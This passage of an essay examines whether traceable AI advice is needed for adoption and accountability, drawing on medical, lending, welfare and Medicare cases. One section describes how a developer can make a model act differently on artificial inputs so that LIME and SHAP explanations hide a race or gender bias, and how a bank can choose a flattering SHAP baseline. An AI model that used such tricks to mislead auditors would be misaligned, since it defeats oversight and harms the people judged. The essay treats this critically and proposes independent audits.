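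Supporters of the argument cite evidence that users want traces, that traces raise uptake, and that traces improve decisions, but any of these claims can be true without the others. An officer might ask for reasons and then never read them, as clinicians reportedly did with the facts that the HTI-1 rule required. Or the officer might read them and accept more of the system's advice, including bad advice.

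### What doctors asked for in 1981

The classic evidence that users want traces comes from Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. They surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that would advise on diagnosis and treatment. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford University course on medical computing, and the other 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or had links with it. The physicians rated 15 possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

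| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions on diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The survey had no question that made doctors choose between explanations and accuracy, so it doesn't show that they cared more about explanations. Its two questions about accuracy were about perfection, which human doctors don't achieve either. Teach and Shortliffe took the answers to mean that physicians would accept a program as reliable as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself.

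They also predicted that doctors would reject a program that "dogmatically offers advice", however accurate it was. The survey couldn't test that prediction because it gave nobody a program to use or refuse. Almost half of the physicians had no experience with computers. Learning about the technology made the course participants ask more of it. Among those who answered again afterwards, the average rating across all the demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but the number of computer applications they would accept, out of eight, hardly changed.

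MYCIN, a program Shortliffe built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics and could show the rules behind its advice, but it never entered routine use in hospitals. Traceable advice was therefore not enough for adoption, although it might still have been necessary.

Teach and Shortliffe recommended that explanations be "understandable and persuasive", but an unfaithful explanation can be both.

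Later studies also found that clinicians want to understand these systems. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, hospital staff awaiting a new alert wanted to know how its developers had built the model and which factors it used to make predictions. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites a study by Diprose and colleagues in which physicians trusted a system more when they could understand and explain its logic. The Diprose result is a correlation between attitudes, and neither study shows that people use a system more when it is explained to them.

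### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs, and doctors have to treat it quickly. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed American hospital that used TREWS, a machine learning system for detecting sepsis. TREWS had replaced a simple rule that raised an alert if a patient had at least two standard signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure.

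Anyone could trace the old alert by checking a few measurements, but one physician called it "irritating" because it kept repeating after staff had ruled out sepsis. TREWS calculated a risk score from many measurements and the patient's history. All of the 20 preferred TREWS to the old alert, although none fully understood how it calculated the score and some wrongly thought it checked fixed thresholds as the old alert did.

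Staff who used TREWS didn't expect that understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading about how its developers had tested it. They also valued being able to question the developers and adjust how readily it raised alerts. TREWS could show which factors had mattered most, but staff had little time to look.

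Some clinicians did want to know where the system came from. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test it, and whether they resembled the doctor's own. Another clinician said that using a tool means applying its creators' judgement. A document written once for the whole hospital could cover such questions, at much lower cost than tracing the computation behind every alert.

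The hospital's version also raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. This meant less warning time, but the doctor could check the alert at the bedside. Similarly, a bank's system could show the officer a fact that can be verified in the file, such as repayments at 38% of income.

Over two years at five hospitals, staff recorded an assessment for 89% of TREWS's 31,591 alerts, whereas Henry and colleagues report response rates of 6% to 45% for most such systems. Staff kept responding even though they didn't fully understand the system and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they assessed, presumably because missing a case of sepsis is much worse than checking a patient who doesn't have it.

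This is good evidence that people can adopt a system without tracing its computation. It doesn't show that explanations have no effect, because no comparable group used TREWS without explanations. The interviews covered only people who used the system in their daily work, so they may have missed its strongest critics. The paper's affiliations also include Bayesian Health, a company that sells this kind of software, so some of the research came from people with a commercial interest.

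At hospitals using another system, Sepsis Watch, specially trained nurses monitored the model's output and passed their own assessment to emergency doctors. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that the system's designers had replaced a numerical risk score with three coloured categories to make it easier to read. The nurses liked the display, even though it gave less information. The doctors could question a nurse who had looked at the case, which may have been more useful to them than a list of factors.

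People may have an AI system and still not act on its advice. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians assessed 362 sepsis alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other clinicians said that an alert had changed a patient's care. According to the review, this shouldn't be treated as a rejection of AI. Staff may ignore an accurate alert if it arrives late, repeats what they know or doesn't suggest anything they can do.

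### Explaining a decision to colleagues

The strongest evidence for the precondition argument concerns professionals' obligations to one another. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, draw on their observations of breast cancer screening and treatment in Britain. In the screening programme, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, before deciding whether to call the patient back. Each records findings in terms the other will understand, so either can question the other's reading.

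In one trial, software marked suspicious areas on the images. The radiologists had to be able to justify accepting or ignoring each mark. The software didn't explain its marks, so the radiologists worked out their own reasons from the mark's position, their knowledge of breast anatomy and their memory of how the software had behaved before. It also marked many harmless features, which created extra work.

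For patients who need treatment, radiologists, pathologists, consultants and nurses meet to agree on a plan. Each specialist presents findings, and the others can challenge them. The meeting works somewhat like a forum in Bovens's sense, though a friendly one. An explanation that satisfies one doctor at a screen may not help much in this meeting.

At the bank, the officer might have to defend the refusal to a credit committee. A chart showing that time in the job had the largest weight would help less than the lending policy and the verified bank statements. Procter and colleagues argue that advice has to give professionals material they can use to explain a decision themselves, in a form their organisation recognises.

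They also gave several reasons why an accurate system would still need to account for its advice. Its accuracy may vary by lesion type, by hospital and over time. Radiologists have to keep showing one another that they are trustworthy, even when they have a good record. And even if the system were as accurate as a radiologist, the human radiologist would still need something to say about a disputed case.

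Procter and colleagues propose a "system biography", a searchable record of past cases that shows what the system advised, what staff did and how each case turned out. A radiologist could look up similar images and see how often the software had been right. The bank could build one from its audit trail, but would have to add whether borrowers repaid. The record would help an officer defend using the system without revealing anything about how the system computes its advice.

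Their observations support the claim that professionals need to explain their decisions, but they didn't measure whether explanations increase adoption. Some of the fieldwork was already old when they published it, and the software they observed was much weaker than current systems. They reasonably reply that better software doesn't remove the duty to explain decisions to colleagues. But a system biography, test results and checkable facts can satisfy much of that duty, so it doesn't follow that people will adopt only systems whose computation they can trace.

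### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Two business surveys from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions. The research company IDC ran the first, and Sage, which sells accounting software, published the results in *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026). *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026) describes them in more detail. The second survey came from FT Longitude, the Financial Times' research arm. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports that the software companies SAS and Microsoft commissioned it.

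| | Finance leaders | Bank executives |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Sage | SAS and Microsoft |
| Who answered | 2,275 finance managers at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees | 300 bank executives in 31 countries |
| Headline | 71% would reject a 99% accurate tool that could not explain its answers | 76% expect AI to make risk and credit decisions on its own within five years |
| What the answer measures | What they say they would do in an imagined case | What they expect to happen |

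The 71% and 76% figures don't contradict each other. The finance managers work in areas such as invoices and company accounts, where an auditor may ask about any figure, and few of the managers decide on loans. The bank executives were making a prediction, and people can expect a change without wanting it. An autonomous system can also be traceable. For example, a scorecard can refuse loans without human help, and anyone can check its sum.

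Two accounts of the same survey word its main finding differently. Permenter and Bindels write that 71.3% of the managers would "veto" a 99% accurate system that lacked a "reasoning trace", whereas Sage describes the system as a tool that couldn't explain its answers. A reasoning trace may not reflect how a system reached its answer, so these managers might approve a system they still couldn't trace. Sage also states that 63% of respondents were in North America, but Permenter and Bindels's numbers imply 46%. Permenter and Bindels found similar views in both regions, so the discrepancy probably makes little difference to the 71.3% figure.

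More relevantly, 63% of executives in the bank survey would accept a black box that performed better than an explainable model. Reports differ on how strongly the executives endorsed this. Noto writes that they "would choose" such a model. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, writes that they are "willing to use" it, and EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) says they "would consider" it. The executives were also comparing a black box with an explainable model that performed worse, whereas the finance managers were judging one system on its own.

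Both surveys also asked about current practice. According to Gibson, 299 of the 300 banks already use AI in credit and risk decisions, but this includes traditional models, some of which may be readable. Of the executives, 82% said their banks use generative AI for decision-making, which is more telling because language models can't yet be traced reliably. Only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI, so these banks don't seem to have waited for accountability before adopting it.

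The finance managers reported spending about 12.9 hours a week checking AI output, and said that reconstructing how the AI had reached its results took up about 26% of the time it saved. Many of them are therefore already using output that lacks an adequate trace, and paying staff to construct one. This counts against the prediction that they would refuse such tools, though it is a good reason to want better ones.

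Sage reports that 54% of respondents would pay extra for transparency. Permenter and Bindels found that about one in six would pay 20% to 49% more, and about 4% would pay more than that. If these figures come from the same question, most of the 54%, or roughly a third of all respondents, would pay a premium of less than 20%.

Traceability may affect how much authority people give a system more than whether they use it. Only 10% of the bank executives said that AI already makes credit or risk decisions on its own at scale, according to EconoTimes. Their reasons for limiting such decisions included a lack of trust in data quality (79%) and regulatory or compliance concerns (77%). In the finance survey, about 65% were interested in software that corrects errors by itself, provided that a person approves each correction. An officer may accept untraceable advice from a system but object if the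 bank lets it send refusals directly.

All these answers come from managers describing their own organisations, and the sponsors benefit from the results. Sage advertises explainable AI, and SAS sells tools for governing AI. But other business sources describe a similar pattern. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. In the consultancy Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), only 18% of banking executives were sure their AI controls would pass an independent audit, but Grant Thornton also found that 54% of banks were expanding AI across several functions.

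### An experiment with intensive care doctors

Experiments can separate what people say from what they do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 sepsis cases each on a computer. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor saw some cases without advice, some with the doses other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI recommendation, and some with an AI recommendation plus a list of the factors behind it.

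| What the doctor saw | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | Typical time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | baseline | baseline | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The changes are increases or decreases from the doses that doctors chose without advice. AI recommendations changed both doses by a statistically significant amount, and explanations had no measurable further effect. The doctors spent about as long on cases with explanations as on the others, so they may not have studied the explanations closely.

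The doctors' opinions did not predict their behaviour well. The AI's advice had influenced their prescriptions, yet when they rated afterwards how likely they were to use such a system, trainees gave an average of 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors 2.16. Doctors who found the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who didn't, and doctors with a favourable attitude to AI weren't significantly more likely to follow its advice. These results are a reason to treat surveys with caution, including the one from 1981.

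A better explanation might have had more effect in this study, which gave doctors only a list of influential factors. Some doctors thought the factors made little medical sense. The doctors were also treating imaginary patients and faced no consequences, so they lacked the accountability that is supposed to make professionals want a trace. The study measured influence on single decisions rather than whether a hospital would buy the system or keep using it.

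### Explanations and overreliance

Nagendran and colleagues couldn't tell whether the advice improved decisions, because experts don't agree on the right doses for these patients. They review earlier experiments that could measure this, and the results are mixed:

- In an experiment outside medicine, people followed advice more closely when it came with an explanation, but poor explanations influenced them as much as good ones.
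- When 50 general practitioners received incorrect AI advice about a skin problem, only 10% correctly disagreed with it.
- Explanations didn't protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations about psychiatric medication.
- In a study of chest X-rays, explanations made people without specialist training more accurate but didn't do the same for specialists.

Overreliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and an explanation can make it worse simply by being persuasive. Suppose a bank's system is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, officers accept 70% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. They accept 56 correct recommendations and reject six wrong ones, making 62 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 90% of both kinds. They accept 72 correct recommendations but reject only two wrong ones, making 74 correct decisions.

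Decisions have improved overall only because the system was usually right, and the officers now accept 18 bad recommendations instead of 14. If the system were right about just 40 of the 100 applications, the same explanations would reduce the number of correct decisions from 46 to 42. To help officers tell good advice from bad, explanations would have to make them accept more good recommendations without accepting more bad ones. A bank should therefore test explanations on cases where it knows that the system is wrong. Asking officers whether they like the explanations, or counting how often they agree with the system, would not reveal that they accept more bad advice.

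Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reviewed research on experts in several professions and concluded that explanation techniques are rarely effective in practice. Experts tend either to rely too much on opaque systems or to refuse to use them, and they often find the explanations too technical or irrelevant to the task. This partly supports the claim that people adopt AI systems only when they can trace the advice, since opacity puts some experts off. But it also suggests that adding an explanation often won't persuade them to use the system.

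Explanations from language models could have a larger effect. They read like a colleague's reasoning, and an officer can ask the model questions about them, whereas the doctors in Nagendran's experiment saw only a list of factors. This might raise uptake, but it could also make wrong advice more convincing. Results for older kinds of explanation are therefore weak evidence about how officers would treat a language model's reasons.

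### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine strongly suggests that professionals can answer for decisions they can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked, and researchers still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. A doctor who prescribes lithium can justify the choice by citing trials that show it helps.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting more lung cancer and dying more often than those who took neither.

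On this view, a hospital should ask whether a system performs its task better than the alternatives. Doctors' judgements are often hard to trace too. Several authors have called it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer a less accurate system because staff can understand it. If a hospital makes that choice, some patients may go undiagnosed.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond that a system's benefits depend on whether clinicians use it. If clinicians prefer interpretable systems, designers have a reason to build them even if they are less accurate. Suppose a black box would detect 90 of 100 cases of a disease, but doctors act on only half of its correct alerts. It would help them catch 45 cases. A readable system that detects 80 would help them catch 64 if they acted on four-fifths of its correct alerts. The argument holds if readability increases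 use by that much. The intensive care experiment and the TREWS interviews suggest that it may not, though neither compared a readable model with a black box of similar quality.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a pill stays the same after its trial, whereas a vendor may update a model, and the patients it is used on may change. The objection is right that the hospital does not need to trace how the model computed its advice, but the hospital does have to keep testing the system, which requires records of the version, the advice and the outcome.

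Reading a model can also reveal mistakes that an accuracy test misses. In one case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they recovered. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing the network on that specific decision could have exposed the problem, but the researchers could see and correct the same pattern in a readable model before anyone used it on a patient.

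The argument is weaker for lending. A bank can't easily prove that its system is accurate, because it doesn't find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. To estimate this, it would have to approve some of them anyway or find out how they repaid loans from other lenders. Applicants also have a legal right to reasons in many cases, and a high accuracy figure doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

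### Other routes to adoption

If traceable advice isn't the only way to persuade professionals to adopt an AI system, a bank could compare it with demonstrated accuracy, more control over the system, and protection from liability.

Clinicians say evidence of accuracy matters to them. The intensive care doctors rated evidence from randomised trials 3.33 out of 5 for importance, compared with 3.01 for observational studies. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would convince them to act on an alert before they saw any symptoms, some mentioned trials. Others said they would have to dismiss an alert and later learn that the patient had sepsis. A bank could give loan officers similar experience by running a new system for a year without showing them its advice, then showing them which loans it had judged differently and how those loans turned out. This would reveal cases where the officers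 approved a borrower who later defaulted, but not cases where they refused a borrower who would have repaid.

Giving staff control over the system may be cheaper. At the TREWS hospital, staff could adjust the sensitivity of alerts, and their feedback led the developers to delay alerts until there was something to check. Henry and colleagues think this involvement probably made staff more receptive, but they had no comparison group, so its effect is uncertain. At the bank, a lending team could decide which applications the system flags for a closer look. The bank would need to log such changes, because officers could also adjust the system until it stopped disagreeing with them.

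Liability cover addresses the first step of the precondition argument. A bank could promise not to discipline an officer for following an approved system, or a vendor could agree to pay for certain errors. The officer would then have less to fear from following advice that nobody could explain. This might increase adoption, but it would also give the officer less reason to look for mistakes.

Fear of lawsuits may not be the main reason professionals want explanations. The physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey thought it slightly unlikely, on average, that computer advisers would cause serious legal and ethical problems, but they rated explanations as their most important demand. Liability cover would do little to help an officer who has to justify a refusal to colleagues or tell an applicant what to do differently.

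## Does tracing a recommendation make anyone answerable for it?

Tracing a recommendation makes someone answerable only if a person or body with power over the decision uses the trace. People usually need a trace to challenge a single decision, but a court can sometimes hold an institution to account without one by ruling that it shouldn't act on advice nobody can check. Even when anyone could trace a system's recommendations with a calculator, officials can ignore complaints about the system for years.

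### Scores that Houston's teachers couldn't check

In the early 2010s, the Houston school district began using a score called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS, the software company that later co-sponsored the survey of bank executives, calculated the score, which estimated how much a teacher's pupils had improved on standardised tests compared with pupils across Texas. Teachers received their scores but couldn't check them, because SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district.

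Several teachers and their union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. A typing mistake or a programming fault could produce a wrong score, and the teacher had no way to find the error. Each score also depended on the others, so the district said that correcting one would mean recalculating them all. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while nobody could verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal fees.

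The teachers could stop the practice without tracing their scores, although they needed a trace to challenge the scores themselves. The judge wrote that if secrecy made the process unfair, the remedy was to drop the policy and let SAS keep its secrets. He rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. The settlement did not establish whether any teacher's score had been wrong.

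### A secret risk score with warnings

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His score on COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin compared with a short rule list, indicated a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the score when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

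In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence even though he could check only his questionnaire answers and criminal record, not how COMPAS weighed them to produce his risk score. The trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without the score. But the court limited how judges could use COMPAS in future, ruling that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that include a score must carry warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised questions about how it rates minority offenders.

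With these warnings, judges know to be sceptical but not in which cases. If "high risk" is wrong for one defendant in three, a judge who can't see the calculation doesn't know whether it is wrong for this one. The court also relied on the trial judge's account, after sentencing, of what had influenced him. A loan officer might say just as sincerely that the system's advice made no difference. The intensive care doctors in Nagendran's experiment changed their prescriptions after seeing AI advice, then said they were unlikely to use such a system.

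The Houston and Wisconsin rulings seem to conflict because the courts took different views of how much the scores mattered. Houston could dismiss a teacher largely because of a score, whereas the Wisconsin court believed that Loomis's score had not changed his sentence. A court may therefore demand a trace only if it thinks the advice affected the decision, which is hard to establish without a trace.

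### Robodebt's simple mistake

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning. Unemployment benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and compared this average with the income they had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed and a person couldn't supply payslips or other evidence, officials calculated a debt from the average.

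Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and reported no income for the next 13 fortnights. Averaged over the whole year, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000. The government could then demand benefits back from someone who had reported their income correctly.

Many people spotted the mistake. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan had no legal basis, and journalists and welfare advocates publicly explained the averaging within months of the scheme's full launch in 2016. The national ombudsman criticised the letters to recipients in 2017 but did not decide whether the debts were lawful. That year, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began to overturn individual debts, because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The tribunal didn't publish these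 decisions, and officials neither appealed against them nor changed the method for everyone else.

The government gave way only after Deanna Amato, who had received one of these debts, challenged it in the Federal Court. In November 2019 it conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million, and a class-action settlement later brought the total of refunds, cancelled debts and compensation to about A$1.8 billion. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

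Robodebt had forums from the start, and the tribunal could impose a consequence, but only in the case in front of it. The method's simplicity helped in the end, because a lawyer could use one person's payslips to show a court the fault. Proving a similar fault in a neural network would probably have required expert witnesses and taken even longer.

### Ananny and Crawford on the limits of transparency

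*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. Williams and colleagues cite it to support the point that disclosure achieves little unless someone can understand the information disclosed. Robodebt fits another of the ten limits, that transparency can be disconnected from power. If officials can safely ignore what people discover, publishing more may only make the public cynical.

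Several of the other limits would affect the bank too. It could hide an awkward fact among thousands of pages, or expose applicants' private details by publishing too much. It could also publish an accurate description of a model, then make it out of date by updating the model a month later. Ananny and Crawford also doubt that people can understand a system just by looking inside it. They recommend examining how its software, staff and institutions work together. For the loan, that would include the officer's targets and the vendor's contract.

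Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often disclosure fails. It gives good reason not to assume that publishing a trace is enough to ensure accountability, but the Houston teachers would still have been better off with one.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance for older Americans, started WISeR, the six-state pilot mentioned earlier. Doctors in the pilot who want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, must first get a private company's approval. The companies use AI to assess requests, and a clinician must review every denial. Each company earns a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, but loses that payment if a patient overturns the denial on appeal. Poor quality scores reduce a company's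 payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records the Electronic Frontier Foundation released in September.

Doctors and patients can trace very little of this. The public doesn't know how the companies' AI works or what data they trained it on. According to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*, providers complain that denials often lack a clear explanation, which slows appeals. In Washington State, only the employee who submitted a request can see updates on it, so a hospital may have to wait for that person to return to work.

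CMS could question the companies from the beginning, and did so privately. EFF sued for the records in March. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages on 27 October. The pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

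| Company and state | What CMS told the company | What the company replied |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three days | It took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | It had joined about a month late, and the faults were technical |
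| Virtix Health, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal still didn't work after an extended deadline; CMS threatened to withhold payments | No written reply in the release |

The letters are good evidence that these companies were badly prepared, but they don't show why any company's AI flagged a request or, as Hanson notes, that patients lost care they needed. The September records raise more serious questions about the decisions. Two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Virtix may have been too strict, or doctors in its state may have been ordering many treatments of little value, the problem CMS designed WISeR to address.

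One record also shows that approval rates alone could mislead. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Someone comparing states' approval rates without knowing this might have thought Ohio's AI system was approving an unusually high share of requests.

The consequences have been modest so far. CMS set deadlines and demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer. Congress's auditors concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress first. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, and a House committee's attempt to cut off the pilot's funding stalled. The pilot can run until the end of 2031.

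For individual patients, an ordinary appeal has been more useful than the lawsuit. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a Washington patient named Edgerly, whose back pain kept him at home. The company denied his injection on 4 March, and his provider appealed. Approval came on 30 March, over seven weeks after he first applied but months before the public records came out.

### Where the Texas approval rates came from

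The Texas approval rates given earlier, 62% from the AI and 84% after clinical review, were public by late June, when PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* credited them to Washington Post Intelligence. That was about three months before EFF's first release. Nonalgorithmic presents the rates alongside the October records, but they didn't originate in EFF's lawsuit. Neither EFF's account of its September records nor its index of everything released mentions them.

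The figures may not show clinicians overruling the AI either. PYMNTS describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission", and the vendor, Cohere Health, sends requests flagged by its AI to a clinician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR’s Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. The AI may therefore have approved 62 of every 100 requests and passed the other 38 to clinicians without a recommendation, and the clinicians then approved 22 of those. In that case, the system would have sorted requests as intended. If the AI had instead recommended refusing all 38, clinicians would have disagreed with it in 58% of those cases.

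An auditor could tell these apart only with the full record of each request, including any documents the doctor sent before the clinician decided. The bank would face the same problem, because a high rate of disagreement between officers and the system could mean that the system is poor or only that it refers the hard cases.

### The moral crumple zone

CMS defends WISeR mainly by saying that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). EFF questions whether those clinicians have enough time and authority to override the system. If they don't, they could end up responsible for decisions they barely control.

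Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish stresses that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

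A detailed trace doesn't necessarily stop blame from falling mainly on the human operator. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators had the car's data and a video of the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and only the driver was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

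The bank's log could shift blame towards the loan officer, who agreed after 42 seconds, if it leaves out the manager who set the officer's workload. If the bank expects 400 decisions in a seven-hour day, the officer has 63 seconds for each, and 42 seconds looks much less careless. A fair trace would include that target and whether officers get into trouble for disagreeing with the system. If the officer had plenty of time and a free choice, the officer would deserve more of the blame.

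### Explanations from an interested party

An explanation is weaker evidence if it comes from the organisation under investigation. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running altered copies of an application through the model, and these copies can look unlike any real application, such as one from a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A dishonest developer could exploit this by making the model behave differently when an application looks artificial. The explanation would then describe how the model treats artificial applications rather than real ones.

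In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models whose decisions about real people depended on race or gender, but whose LIME and SHAP explanations often pointed to harmless factors. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The experiment shows that such deception is possible, but it is not evidence that lenders practise it.

An organisation can also mislead people without rigging anything. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers disputes in which the giver and the receiver of an explanation want different things. The organisation usually has several defensible methods and settings available, so it can pick the explanation that suits it.

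Suppose a model adds 10 percentage points to the estimated risk of anyone who lives in a certain district, and one applicant in ten lives there. This raises the average estimate across all applicants by 1 point. If the bank uses all applicants as the comparison group, SHAP attributes 9 points of a resident's estimated risk to the district. If the bank uses only other residents, SHAP attributes zero. Both calculations are correct, but a bank accused of discriminating against the district would much prefer to show the second.

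Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for such disputes. They also observe that anyone with enough access to check an explanation could test the model directly for discrimination without the explanation.

### Evidence that the bank doesn't control

This objection is strongest when the bank controls the model, the explanation and the records. A forum can rely more on a trace if the bank has to give up some of that control.

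The most important step is to give an independent auditor access to the model. The auditor could run real applications through it, change only the district, and count how many recommendations change. The auditor has to choose the test, because the choice can determine the result. Li and colleagues, who study software that recommends films and products, propose that the reviewing forum decide in advance which outcome is in dispute, which components the audit may change, and which later steps the auditor must rerun. Otherwise, two audits of the same outcome can reach different judgements. Li and colleagues add that finding the responsible component does not settle anyone's intent or liability, or the remedy.

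The bank's reasons should also be specific enough for an applicant to prove them wrong. "Our system considered your overall profile" is too vague to dispute usefully. An applicant can check "your repayments were 38% of your income" against bank statements, and an auditor can check "two more months in the job would have been enough" by running the file again.

Finally, the bank has to keep the original model and file, and an outsider has to hold their digital fingerprints. Otherwise, if the bank expected an audit, it could replace a biased model with a fair one and truthfully explain how the fair one works.

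These steps would make most of the tricks described above much harder, but they depend on an auditor who is willing to find fault. An auditor whom the bank selects and pays may be reluctant to do so if it hopes to be hired again. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors itself.

### Liability, outcome audits and insurance

A forum could also judge a system by its results without examining its method. This would avoid the problem of misleading explanations, and it could work even for a language model whose computation nobody can trace.

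Most lawsuits require proof that someone did something wrong. Ziegler (2026) describes a Minnesota case in which the plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used AI in place of medical professionals and overrode physicians' judgements about what care was necessary. To prove that, they will probably need records of what the software recommended and what staff did next.

Strict liability makes a company pay for certain harms even if it was not careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, applies this principle to software. A claimant still has to show a defect, harm and a link between them. But courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. The directive therefore shifts some of the burden of an untraceable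 system from the claimant to the company.

It wouldn't help the loan applicant, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. A legislature could write a broader rule. If the applicant borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at 14% interest instead of 9%, the refusal would cost about €500 in the first year, and the bank could pay that sum. Someone would still have to decide whether the refusal was wrong, and the bank can't know whether the applicant would have repaid.

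Outcome audits look for patterns across many decisions. Suppose the bank approves 60% of applicants over 30 and 42% of younger ones. The ratio of the two rates is 0.7, below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies have long used as a warning sign in hiring. A regulator could then demand a justification without knowing how the system works. The pattern alone wouldn't show whether the bank had treated younger applicants unfairly or whether younger borrowers had repaid less often.

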